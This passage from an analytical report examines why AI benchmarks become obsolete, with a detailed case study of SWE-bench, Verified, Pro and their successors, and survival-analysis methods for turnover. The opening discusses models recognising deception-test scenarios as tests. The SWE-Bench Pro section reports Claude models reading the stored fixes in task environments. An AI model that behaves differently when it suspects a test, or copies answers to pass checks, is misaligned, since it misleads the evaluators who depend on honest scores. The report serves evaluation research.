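The fix needed determines whether this is a fault of protocol or a broken link. If the scenarios contain obvious clues, such as made-up company names or a choice that is too neat, the evaluator can remove them and run the test again. The construct and the basic situations stay the same, so the fault lies in the protocol or the wording of the items.

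Repairs of this kind stop working when the recognition rate is high enough. At q = 80%, the model still takes 200 of 1,000 scenarios to be real. If the evaluator can tell which 200, they should yield about 20 cases of deception, enough to estimate the 10% rate. At q = 99%, only ten scenarios are left, with one expected case, which is too few to estimate the rate. If better scenarios do not lower the recognition rate, the score no longer tracks that model's behaviour in use, though the test may still work for older models that recognise fewer of the scenarios. The evaluator then needs evidence from real use, such as records of what the model did for customers.

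## Replacement by a successor, and the case of SWE-bench

An evaluation can also become obsolete because someone publishes a better one, even if the old one still works. The definition of obsolescence assumes a well-informed user who knows the results of other evaluations, and a good new test can make the old one redundant for that user. Replacement is therefore distinct from the other four ways, though it can look like a response to them because people also switch tests after the old one has become useless through saturation or leaks.

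The two situations differ in whether the old test could still change a user's conclusion if the successor did not exist. If it could, the successor made the old test obsolete. If not, the old test had already failed for another reason. The successor must also be usable for answering the same question about the same models, since a new chemistry test does not make a physics test redundant.

People often keep using a test after it can no longer rank the best models. The annual image-recognition contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, ended in 2017, but researchers still report ImageNet accuracy for new methods. Developers kept quoting MMLU after the best scores neared its ceiling, even though the harder MMLU-Pro had appeared in 2024, so a successor's release is weak evidence that people have dropped the old test. Both ImageNet and MMLU can still be useful for small models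 and for comparisons with older results, which makes continued use weak evidence that a test still works at the frontier.

The SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks went through several replacements in little more than two years, for different reasons.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023 with 2,294 tasks, according to Digital Applied (2026). Each task starts from an issue, a user's report of a bug or a missing feature, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before programmers fixed the problem, and has to fix it itself. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

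The project's programmers wrote those tests for their own fix, so some tests check details that the report never mentions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from the scikit-learn library in which the model had to produce a warning with an exact wording. The programmers had settled that wording in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. It dropped a task if any of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the sample. It released 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original benchmark.

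Those two scores also allow a rough check on the screening. The tasks that passed the screening made up 31.7% of the sample, and at a success rate of 33.2% they account for 10.5 of GPT-4o's original 16 points. The other 5.5 points must have come from the rejected tasks, which means GPT-4o solved about 8% of them. The rejected tasks were much harder to solve, but many were still possible, and OpenAI said the filter was probably overzealous.

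The original SWE-bench was still usable when SWE-bench Verified was released. The best entries scored about 20%, which left plenty of room for improvement, and its faults had been there since its release. It became redundant because Verified measured the same ability with a cleaner subset of the same tasks. This is the clearest case in the SWE-bench family of a successor making a test obsolete.

### Two audits and an effective ceiling

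Verified also had faulty tasks, and estimates of how many varied widely. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025), Brand and Denain looked at 85 tasks that none of the five leading entries had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid. Extending that rate to the other unsolved tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two entries had solved raised it to 10%.

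OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, reported many more faults. The company selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault the engineers reported. The reviewers found serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks.

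The most common problem, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. In a task from the project pylint, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the description did. For one task from the mathematics library sympy, the human fix dealt with three issues, but the description given to the model covered only one of them.

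These figures give a rough upper limit for a model that has no inside knowledge of the tasks:

flawed tasks = 0.594 × 138 ≈ 82

effective ceiling = (500 − 82) / 500 ≈ 84%

The best recorded score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. By this reckoning, the leading model could gain less than 3 more points, and progress was slow because of the test rather than the models.

The ceiling is approximate. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model can sometimes pass an unfair test by guessing a name or following the project's conventions. If a model passed a quarter of the 82 flawed tasks, the ceiling would rise to about 88%. With Brand and Denain's error rates, it would be between 90% and 95%. The ceiling could also be lower, because the audit left out every task that o3 solved consistently, and some of those may have unfair tests that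 o3 passed from memory.

The same selection of failed tasks includes few tests that are too lenient, because a model tends to pass them. Such tests raise scores, and the ceiling calculation does not account for them.

### Solving tasks that should be nearly impossible

GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not specified in the task description. The model's written reasoning mentioned that such a parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software, a detail from the release notes. A model can guess one unstated name, but solving 31 such tasks suggests that it had seen the fixes or text about them.

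OpenAI looked for more direct evidence by having GPT-5 question three other models about every task, over 15 turns and with varying prompts. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answers away. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task's description and fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted verbatim a programmer's comment from the fix for another task.

This is strong evidence of exposure. OpenAI also wrote that models which had seen a task were more likely to solve it, but did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

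Contamination also affects how to interpret the ceiling. Suppose the model that scored 80.9% had also solved 31 of the flawed tasks. It would then have solved about 374 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89%, leaving more than 40 unsolved. Unfair tests lowered the model's score, while prior knowledge of the tasks raised it, so a score close to 84% did not prove that the model had run out of solvable tasks.

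Later scores were well above the estimate. A June table by R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% and Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%. The higher score is about 477 solved tasks, so Mythos 5 passed at least 59 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered flawed. It may have remembered details, inferred them from the surrounding code, or benefited from repairs to the tests. Some of the reviewers' verdicts may also have been too harsh.

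Anthropic argued that memorisation did not explain Mythos Preview's gains. It had used a detector to check for memorised solutions, and excluded tasks flagged for any model from every model's score. But the detector mainly checked for reproduced code and comments, so it could miss a model that remembered only a parameter's name.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its retraction

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February and recommended SWE-Bench Pro until better tests existed. Scale AI's Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the public projects have licences requiring anyone who reuses the code to share their own, which Scale expected to discourage developers from training on it. Top models scored about 23% on Pro at launch, compared with more than 70% on Verified.

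OpenAI had checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination and found less than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. But OpenAI reported no audit of Pro's tests, and an independent check of 100 randomly chosen tasks, published the next day, found that Pro's tests were worse than Verified's. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. For example, one task was to let people register on a forum without an email address, but the tests always supplied an address, so they never checked whether registration worked without one. Another task had a different fault. Its tests had been copied from a buggy version of the program, so a correct solution would fail.

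Datacurve, a company that was about to release a competing benchmark, measured grading errors instead of counting faulty tasks. It reports an 8% rate of wrong passes and a 25% rate of wrong failures on Pro. According to VentureBeat, the audit took 30 tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model setups three times on each task, and used a language model as the judge. Datacurve stands to gain from such findings, but they are consistent with the independent check, which also found that Pro's tests erred in both directions.

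OpenAI's own audit followed on 8 July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. Vaughan (2026), in *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis*, notes that OpenAI named no replacement this time.

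The 59.4% for Verified and the 30% for Pro are percentages of different totals. OpenAI's reviewers found faults in 16% of all Verified tasks and 27 to 34% of all Pro tasks, so by these counts Pro was roughly twice as faulty. These counts exclude faults in tasks that nobody reviewed. The Pro audit could also find lenient tests more easily, because its filter was based on successes as well as failures.

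For that reason, the ceiling calculation needs a correction on Pro. The engineers identified lenient tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and these do not lower a model's score. Subtracting only the other 180 broken tasks gives a ceiling of 75%, or 77% using the agents' count. The best score was already 80.3%, so here too a model had passed tasks that it should not have been able to pass.

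One possible reason is that the answers were available during the test. Pro's task environments contained each project's full change history, including the fix. VentureBeat reports Datacurve's finding that Claude models sometimes read it, and the audit flagged more than 12% of the runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 for this. Evaluators can repair this fault in the protocol. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a version that hides the history and blocks access to GitHub, which hosts the projects.

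### DeepSWE and FrontierCode

Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June, three weeks before OpenAI's retraction, because models could copy the solutions. It switched to Datacurve's DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, people wrote these tasks from scratch and never published the solutions in the projects. The reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for Pro.

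The switch changed the ranking. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 at 73. GPT-5.5 itself had not changed. The index was the plain average of three tests, and Codex had scored only 31 points on Pro, so a rise of 11 points in the average means that it scored about 64 on DeepSWE.

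DeepSWE also had faults. *Auditing DeepSWE* found that the reference solutions for four of the 113 tasks failed the tasks' tests. That share is far lower than the one OpenAI found in Pro, but running the reference solutions cannot reveal tests that reject other correct answers.

In October, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, and in November it moved to FrontierCode 2.0. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* mentions no fault in DeepSWE. FrontierCode's standard is more demanding because solutions must be acceptable to a project's maintainer. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* argues that older benchmarks test only whether code works, and cites METR experiments in which maintainers would have rejected many solutions from high-scoring models.

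A buyer who wants code that fits into an existing project can learn more from FrontierCode, but someone who only needs working code might still learn something from DeepSWE, where the best model had solved 70% in June. Unless the best models had reached its ceiling by October, DeepSWE was not yet obsolete for that use when it was retired from the index. Verified and Pro, by contrast, lost their places mainly because of problems that would have existed without any successor.

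### Telling the five ways apart

In early 2026, SWE-bench Verified showed signs of all five ways of becoming obsolete. The table lists the evidence for each, what was missing, and what someone who saw only the scores might have concluded.

| Way | Evidence at the time | Missing evidence | Likely conclusion from scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling saturation | Progress had slowed, and faulty tests implied a limit near 84% | A firm estimate of the attainable maximum | Models are stuck on hard bugs |
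| Contamination | Models recited fixes and solved near-impossible tasks | The number of points this added | Models are getting better at coding |
| Better elicitation | GPT-4o scored 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another | Results for all leading models under their best protocols | A higher score means a better model |
| Loss of construct relevance | Engineers could fix about 90% of the bugs within an hour | Comparisons with real work at several dates | The test is as relevant as before |
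| Replacement | Pro was available and gave lower scores | An audit of Pro's tests | Pro is the better test because it is harder |

Scores alone would have been most misleading for SWE-bench Pro. A best score of 23% could mean that models have plenty of room to improve or that the tests are unfair. To find out why models fail, an evaluator choosing a successor has to read their solutions.

There was strong evidence that scores depended on elicitation, but it did not show that the tasks were flawed. Brand and Denain report that DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% in their setup and 57.6% in its developer's. Results on SWE-bench Pro were just as sensitive to the setup. When CAIS ran both models with a common scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 56.7% to 50.5%, but the developers' own figures put GPT-5.4 ahead by 57.7% to 53.4%. The disagreement came from the protocol, so changing the benchmark would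 not have settled which model was better.

SWE-bench Verified has plausibly lost relevance because people began to give coding agents longer jobs, but nobody had measured how well its scores predicted success at such work in 2024 and again in 2026. Brand and Denain found that half its issues dated from 2020 or earlier and that nearly half came from a single project, the web framework Django, but both facts were already true at release.

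OpenAI's conclusion that gains on Verified no longer reflected real ability also went beyond its evidence. In June, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, a gap of about four standard errors, and the two models ranked in the same order on Pro. Contamination could explain part of the gap on Verified. OpenAI had shown that exposure made the scores untrustworthy, but it had not estimated how much exposure inflated them, so it could not show that they were completely uninformative.

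### Measuring a replacement

The simplest measure is the adoption share, the proportion of new model reports that give a score on a test:

adoption share = reports with a score on the test / all reports in the period

To keep the share comparable, an evaluator should follow a fixed group of developers and count only reports on models that could take the test. Akhtar and colleagues already have much of the data for this count, having collected benchmark mentions from 61 developer reports.

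A benchmark's adoption share can depend on whether one counts models or developers. In R&D World's table of five models, all five have a score on SWE-bench Pro, and four have one on SWE-bench Verified. Those four are all Anthropic's, and the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, has no Verified score. The adoption share of Verified was therefore 80% by model and 50% by developer, four months after OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. Epoch AI also still publishes Verified results, under the label "Flawed".

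Adoption is also a poor guide to quality. Pro had a share of 100% in that table only weeks before OpenAI retracted its recommendation. The measure can show when people switched, but not why. They may switch because a large company advised it, or stay with the old benchmark because their scores on it look good.

#### Agreement during an overlap

While people are running both tests, an evaluator can check whether they rank the same models alike. The usual measure is the Spearman rank correlation. With d for the difference between a model's two ranks and n for the number of models, it is

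ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

The rank correlation ρ equals 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The four models with scores on both Verified and Pro have the same order on each, so ρ = 1. But four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so an exact match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. All four models come from one developer, and a generally stronger model should score higher on both benchmarks.

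Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A successor with a 0.79 correlation to its predecessor is therefore no closer to it than one coding benchmark typically is to another.

High agreement between the old and new tests' rankings supports continuity, but it also means the old test was still ranking models as the new one does. Low agreement may mean the old test had failed, the new one is faulty, or they measure different abilities. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by about 11 points on SWE-bench Pro but trailed it by 12 on DeepSWE, where *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* gives Opus 4.8 58% and GPT-5.5 70%. The scaffolds differed, Pro's environments could reveal the answers, and DeepSWE's tasks were much larger, but the two rankings alone cannot show which of these differences contributed to the reversal.

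#### Linking the old scale to the new one

Models that have taken both tests can also serve to translate scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a common scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's expected score depends on its ability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α that describes how quickly scores rise with ability:

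score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap. Adding the same number to all abilities and difficulties would leave every predicted score unchanged, so the scale has to be fixed by choice. The current version, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, fixes it by setting GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, according to its *Methodology*. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about ability.

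For just two tests, one can work out the link by hand. Let logit(p) stand for ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success. Since both scores depend on the same ability C, the formula implies a straight line between their logits. Drawing it through Opus 4.8 (88.6% on Verified and 69.2% on Pro) and Mythos 5 (95.5% and 80.3%) gives

logit(Pro) ≈ 0.59 × logit(Verified) − 0.41

The line predicts about 77% on Pro for Mythos Preview, which scored 77.8%, and 79% for Claude Fable 5, which scored 80.0%. It predicts Pro scores well within the range of the models that define it. Claude Opus 4.6, with 80.8% on Verified, is outside that range. The line predicts 61% on Pro for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic reported 53.4%.

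Sampling error can't easily explain a difference of nearly 8 points. The protocols may have changed between the two generations, or the newer models may have gained more from knowledge of Verified's tasks. The formula also assumes that scores can rise to 100%, which faulty tests may prevent. If only strong models have been scored on both benchmarks, their results are therefore of little use for converting the scores of weaker ones.

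Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the common scale inherits faults of this kind from its benchmarks. The scale also treats ability as a single number, which suits Verified poorly. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower on Verified than predicted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher, probably because developers specialise. The scale also tends to overestimate the difficulty of new and very hard tests, because few models have done well on them yet. The link between a benchmark and its successor is therefore least certain just after the successor appears, when people need it most.

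Including several similar tests can also distort the scale. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones gives it about twice the weight. Including SWE-bench, Verified and Pro as separate tests could similarly tilt the scale towards fixing bugs. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, so a gain of 10 points need not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. The scale can still show which of two models is stronger across many tests, but comparing rates of progress in distant periods depends on those assumptions.

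### What a break in the series costs

If a new benchmark replaces an old one before evaluators have run the same models on both, they can't score models that developers have since withdrawn on the new one. Evaluators therefore have to link the two tests while the old models and test environments are still available, ideally using models from several developers and with a wide range of abilities.

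Users also lose what they have learned about the old test's faults. By February 2026, three rounds of checking had shown which kinds of task in Verified were unfair, what share of the test they might make up, and where models had prior exposure to the tasks. Pro had no comparable record, so developers who followed OpenAI's advice switched to a test whose faults were mostly unknown, and it turned out to have more faults than Verified.

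OpenAI could instead have published a reduced version of Verified without the tasks its reviewers rejected. Anyone with saved results for each task could then have re-scored old models without rerunning them and continued the series of scores. This would have removed many unfair tests but not the contamination, so the reduced set would have suited tracking older models better than ranking new ones.

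A break matters most when a decision depends on a particular score. OpenAI, for example, uses evaluation results in deciding whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a developer required extra safety checks for any model scoring above 81% on Verified, and wanted to move the rule to Pro. The equivalent threshold would be about 53% based on Opus 4.6's score, but 61% based on the line through the stronger models. A model scoring 57% on Pro would need the checks under the first threshold but not the second.

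## Why a single turnover rate can mislead

Anyone who bases a decision on a benchmark score has to plan for when the benchmark stops working. A single figure, such as "evaluations last about two years", may be enough to decide how often to check an evaluation. But it doesn't show what is likely to go wrong or how much work a repair will take, and a planner needs to know both.

### The case for one number

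People who write standards, train auditors or fund tests often have to set a review interval before anyone has good data. Even a rough interval helps, because if a standard only asks auditors to review their evaluations "when appropriate", careless auditors will never do it and nobody can show that they broke a rule.

A review interval can work even if it is based on a turnover rate that isn't very accurate. Suppose an auditor estimates that half of all evaluations become obsolete within two years, assumes the risk is the same at every age, and reviews them every six months. If the estimate is right, about 16% of the evaluations that worked at one review will have failed by the next. If the true median is one year, the figure is 29%, and if it is four years, 8%. In all three cases, a review that detects failures reliably would catch each one within six months.

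Medicine has tried updating its evidence reviews at a fixed interval. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which summarise all the research on a medical question. It first aimed to update them whenever new evidence appeared, then every two years, and finally according to need and priority (Garner, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016, *When and how to update systematic reviews*). Earlier research cited in *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* found that only 3 to 9% of updates changed a review's results and conclusions. At that rate, Cochrane had to update 11 to 33 reviews for each one that changed in this way.

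AI changes faster than most of medicine, so scheduled reviews of AI evaluations should find more to update. Cochrane's experience is mainly a reason not to redo labor-intensive work on a fixed schedule, but scheduling quick checks is easier to defend.

### What published lifespans count as the end

The host of Epoch AI's podcast estimated that most benchmarks last months and very good ones a year or two. Greg Burnham gave GPQA as an example of a good one. Its developers wrote it at the end of 2023, and he considers it saturated only since the winter of 2025, two years later. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) cites a shorter figure from the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Within 15 months, models went from 33% to an expert level of 70% on PhD-level science questions, the kind GPQA contains. The two figures are compatible because models can match experts well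 before a test stops distinguishing between the best models.

Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, gives two different lifespans for AI evaluations. Its highlights state that evaluations meant to be challenging for years are saturated in months, while a later passage states that harder tests often remain useful for "only a few years". Its main chart uses a different endpoint, the human baseline. SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% of that baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025, although the best raw score was still 80.9% in February 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) instead treated minimal yearly gains as the sign of saturation. The best accuracy on ImageNet was 91% in 2021 and improved by only 0.1 points in 2022.

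Other publications use a fixed score. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once a model reaches 80%, and expects models to pass many of the unsolved ones within one or two years. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses 90%. Among the models that Lee lists, GPT-4 passed 80% on MMLU in 2023 and GPT-4.1 passed 90% in 2025, so the higher threshold delays saturation by about two years.

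*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the strictest threshold. It considers a benchmark dead on arrival if the top model scores 80% at launch, and recommends a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. That is sensible if the goal is to track progress for as long as possible. But Burnham points out that even a benchmark saturated on release can be worth having, because it replaces a vague impression of what models can do with a measurement.

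The site Live in the Future explicitly calculates the two-year figure. It lists launch and saturation dates for six benchmarks, with lifespans from about 1.5 years for SWE-bench Verified to eight years for ImageNet. The median is two years without ImageNet. The site gives no criterion for saturation, and its dates are approximate. For example, it dates MMLU's launch to 2021, while Lee gives 2020.

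The largest study of how benchmarks age is now mainly of historical interest. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers results up to mid-2021 for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision. It traces how the record score on each benchmark rises over time and sorts the curves by shape, using only those with at least five records over at least a year. That leaves 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, about one benchmark in six. Of these, 460 rise steadily, 378 flatten early, and 241 stay flat for a while and then jump.

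Ott and colleagues concluded that a large fraction of benchmarks quickly approached saturation. They did not calculate a typical lifespan, and their curves would not have supported one. They point out that a curve can flatten because models have reached the benchmark's ceiling, because methods have stopped improving or because researchers have lost interest.

### Objections and replies

The dates for GPQA and MMLU show that the choice of endpoint alone can change a benchmark's lifespan by many months or even years. A standards body could make lifespans comparable by always using the same endpoint, but no endpoint suits every use. A buyer wants to know when the best models become indistinguishable, while a safety auditor wants to know when they pass a danger threshold.

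A turnover rate also depends on what is counted, since items, versions, protocols and techniques age at different rates. Even a single set of items can have two lifespans. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a test of knowledge about Taiwan whose questions were chosen to suit the models available in August 2026, with a target score range of 46.9% to 74.6%. By mid-October, only 29 of the 108 models on the leaderboard scored in that range and 22 scored above it, with a best score of 91.6%. The paper puts the "calibration lifetime", the time for which the stated range remains true, at about six weeks. It describes the "discriminative lifetime", the time for which the test separates models, as long, but this is a forecast based on only seven weeks of scores. The evidence for it is a 91-point spread over all 108 models, which does not show how well the test separates the best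 ones.

A turnover rate could use fixed sets of items as its only unit, which is what most people mean by a benchmark. That works for saturation and contamination. But it would mislead evaluators about elicitation, because an evaluator who needs a new scaffold would conclude that they should write new questions.

A third objection is that the samples favour famous benchmarks. The 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied came largely from developers' reports. Ott and colleagues covered many more benchmarks, but only 51% of them had results from three or more dates. They also estimated that their database contained about a third of all record results. That estimate is based on 14 record-setting papers in a sample of 365, so the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to three fifths.

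Famous benchmarks are a fair sample for estimating turnover among public leaderboards, where buyers and auditors mostly rely on them. For other evaluations, the resulting rate could be biased in either direction. Developers try harder to raise their scores on famous benchmarks, which may shorten the benchmarks' lives. But a benchmark that fails within months seldom becomes famous, so the famous ones may be unusually durable. Neither effect applies to a company's private test of how well models process its own invoices.

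Recent evaluations have also had little time to fail. A list of benchmarks with known saturation dates, like the one from Live in the Future, leaves out every benchmark that still works. Statisticians call the lifetimes of those benchmarks censored, meaning that they are known only to exceed a certain length. Similarly, *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 57.2 months between updates, but only for reviews that had at least one update, and 64.3% had none. Counting the rest would make the typical wait longer.

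The end of a data set can also make benchmarks that are still in use look obsolete. Ott and colleagues called a benchmark "disbanded" from the year after which it had no further results. The number of disbanded benchmarks was highest in 2021, which they attribute partly to the cutoff date of their data. Some of those benchmarks may have had new results after that date. Survival statistics can handle this problem, known as censoring, well if somebody keeps records of the evaluations that still work.

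Some failures are reversible. Of the curves Ott and colleagues sorted, 241 (22%) stayed flat and then jumped, so anyone who had declared those benchmarks obsolete during the plateau would have been wrong. This hardly matters for setting a review interval, since reviewers will notice at the next review that the benchmark works again. But if people retire a benchmark at the first sign of failure, nobody will run it on the models that could have made it useful again.

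The last objection is that obsolescence depends only loosely on calendar time. Burnham describes three jumps in ability that each made a group of benchmarks obsolete: GPT-4 for the easier language tasks, the first reasoning models for some mathematics tests, and recently coding agents that work reliably. The same benchmark may last a few months if released just before such a jump, or years if released just after the previous one. Larger token budgets also speed up obsolescence, as AISI's cyberattack tests showed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accordingly treats the weak link between age and saturation in the 60-benchmark study as suggestive, and warns against reading it as a "benchmark-aging law".

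Budgets and audits run on calendar time, but planners could still measure a test's lifespan in capability gains and convert it to years afterwards. Suppose a test separates the best models while the frontier moves through 20 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. If the frontier gains 10 points a year, the test lasts two years, and if it gains 15, the test lasts 16 months. This method works for saturation but less well for contamination, which also depends on how long the questions have been public.

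### Hazards and competing risks

Better data on endpoints, units and survivors could resolve most of these objections. The deeper problem is that a single rate would still combine failures that have different causes. Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades, and their methods also apply to evaluations.

The basic quantity is the hazard, the rate of failure among those that still work. If 200 evaluations work at the start of a month and 10 of them fail during it, the hazard is 10/200 = 0.05 a month, or 0.6 a year. If the hazard h stays constant, the share S of evaluations that still work after t years is

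S(t) = e^(−ht)

and half of them have failed after

median life = ln 2 / h

With a yearly hazard of 0.80, about 55% of evaluation methods fail in the first year. The figure is lower than 80% because the hazard applies only to the methods still working, and their number shrinks throughout the year. The median life is 0.87 years, or about 10 months.

The hazard also accounts for censoring. Suppose a researcher follows 100 such evaluations for one year. About 55 fail, and their median age at failure is 4.8 months, less than half the true median life. This figure is too low because it ignores the 45 evaluations that still work. The 100 evaluations worked for a combined total of about 69 years during the study, including 45 years from the survivors. Dividing 55 failures by 69 years gives the correct hazard of 0.80 per year.

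This calculation assumes that the evaluations a researcher can no longer track have the same prospects as the rest. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* lists three reasons why a medical study may not observe the event of interest in a patient: the patient drops out, the study ends first, or another event makes the event of interest impossible. Similarly, people can stop updating a leaderboard, a study of evaluations can stop collecting data, or users can abandon a benchmark over a leak before any model reaches the ceiling.

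A leak of this kind is a competing risk for saturation. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) uses the example of breast cancer patients, some of whom die of other causes. If researchers treat these patients as lost to follow-up, they calculate how many would die of breast cancer if nothing else could kill them, which is more than the number who actually do.

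The remedy is to estimate a separate hazard for each cause. *Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011) describes how these hazards produce the data in two steps. The sum of the hazards determines when something fails, and their relative sizes at that moment determine the cause. No count of failures by cause exists for AI evaluations, but one is available for the placebo group of a medical trial. Of the 636 patients in that group, 243 had the heart attack, stroke or cardiac death that the researchers were studying, 129 died of something else first, and 264 had had neither when observation ended.

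### Two portfolios with the same rate

The total hides information, as an invented example shows. Two organisations each maintain a large portfolio of evaluations with constant yearly hazards. Each evaluation's hazards add up to 0.80, so the median life is about 10 months in both portfolios.

| Cause | Yearly hazard, portfolio A | Share of failures, A | Yearly hazard, portfolio B | Share of failures, B | Usual remedy |
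|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 0.30 | 37.5% | 0.10 | 12.5% | Harder items |
| Replacement | 0.20 | 25% | 0.10 | 12.5% | Adopt the successor |
| Contamination | 0.15 | 18.75% | 0.05 | 6.25% | Fresh items |
| Better elicitation | 0.10 | 12.5% | 0.50 | 62.5% | New protocol and re-run |
| Lost relevance | 0.05 | 6.25% | 0.05 | 6.25% | A different evaluation |

Saturation is the biggest cause of obsolescence in portfolio A. If its owners found a way to write questions that never saturate, the total hazard would fall from 0.80 to 0.50, but the median life would rise only from 10 months to about 17, because the other four causes would remain. A funder who saw only the 10-month figure and blamed it on saturation would expect a much larger gain.

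In portfolio B, most failures require a new protocol but no new questions. Suppose new items for one evaluation cost $200,000 and a re-run costs $10,000. Per 100 evaluations, portfolio A has about 31 failures from saturation and contamination in the first year and seven from elicitation, and repairing them all costs about $6.3 million. Portfolio B has about ten failures from saturation and contamination and 34 from elicitation, and repairing them costs about $2.4 million. These sums leave out the other two causes, but the two organisations need different budgets and staff.

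The difference does not show in the age at which evaluations fail. If all the hazards are constant, the time of failure depends only on the total hazard, so the median age at failure is the same for every cause. In both portfolios, the median age at saturation is 10 months, although saturation is three times as frequent in portfolio A. Estimating the risk of saturation therefore requires not only a list of saturated benchmarks and their lifespans, but also the number of evaluations that failed for other reasons and the number that still work.

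Using the saturation hazard alone also overstates the share of evaluations that saturate. In portfolio A, about 21% saturate within a year, but this calculation gives 1 − e^(−0.30), or 26%. The higher figure is the share that would saturate if the other causes did not exist and the saturation hazard stayed the same without them.

The single rate is still enough to decide how often to check the evaluations. Any failure is a reason to act, so the interval depends only on the total hazard. In either of the example's portfolios, an auditor who wants no more than a fifth of the evaluations to fail between checks has to check about every three months. Standards writers can therefore keep their review interval, as long as nobody mistakes it for the useful life of the questions.

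### Where the simple model breaks

The calculation for portfolio A assumes that removing saturation leaves the other hazards unchanged. In practice, the causes affect one another. People write successors largely because the old tests saturate. If removing saturation also halved the replacement hazard to 0.10, the total would fall to 0.40 and the median life would be 21 months instead of 17. But evaluators would also use the same questions for longer, so the questions would have more time to leak. If this doubled the contamination hazard to 0.30 and the replacement hazard stayed at 0.20, the median would be only 13 months.

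Contamination and better elicitation, in turn, raise scores and so bring saturation closer. A successful defence against leaks would therefore lower the hazards of both contamination and saturation. Records of past failures cannot settle how strong these links are. Allignol and colleagues note that if one imagines a separate failure time for each cause, one generally cannot tell from the data how those times depend on each other, because only the earliest is ever observed. Developers could run an experiment to help estimate the links, randomly assigning half of a new set of items to a public version, keeping the rest private, and comparing how fast each half loses its power to separate models.

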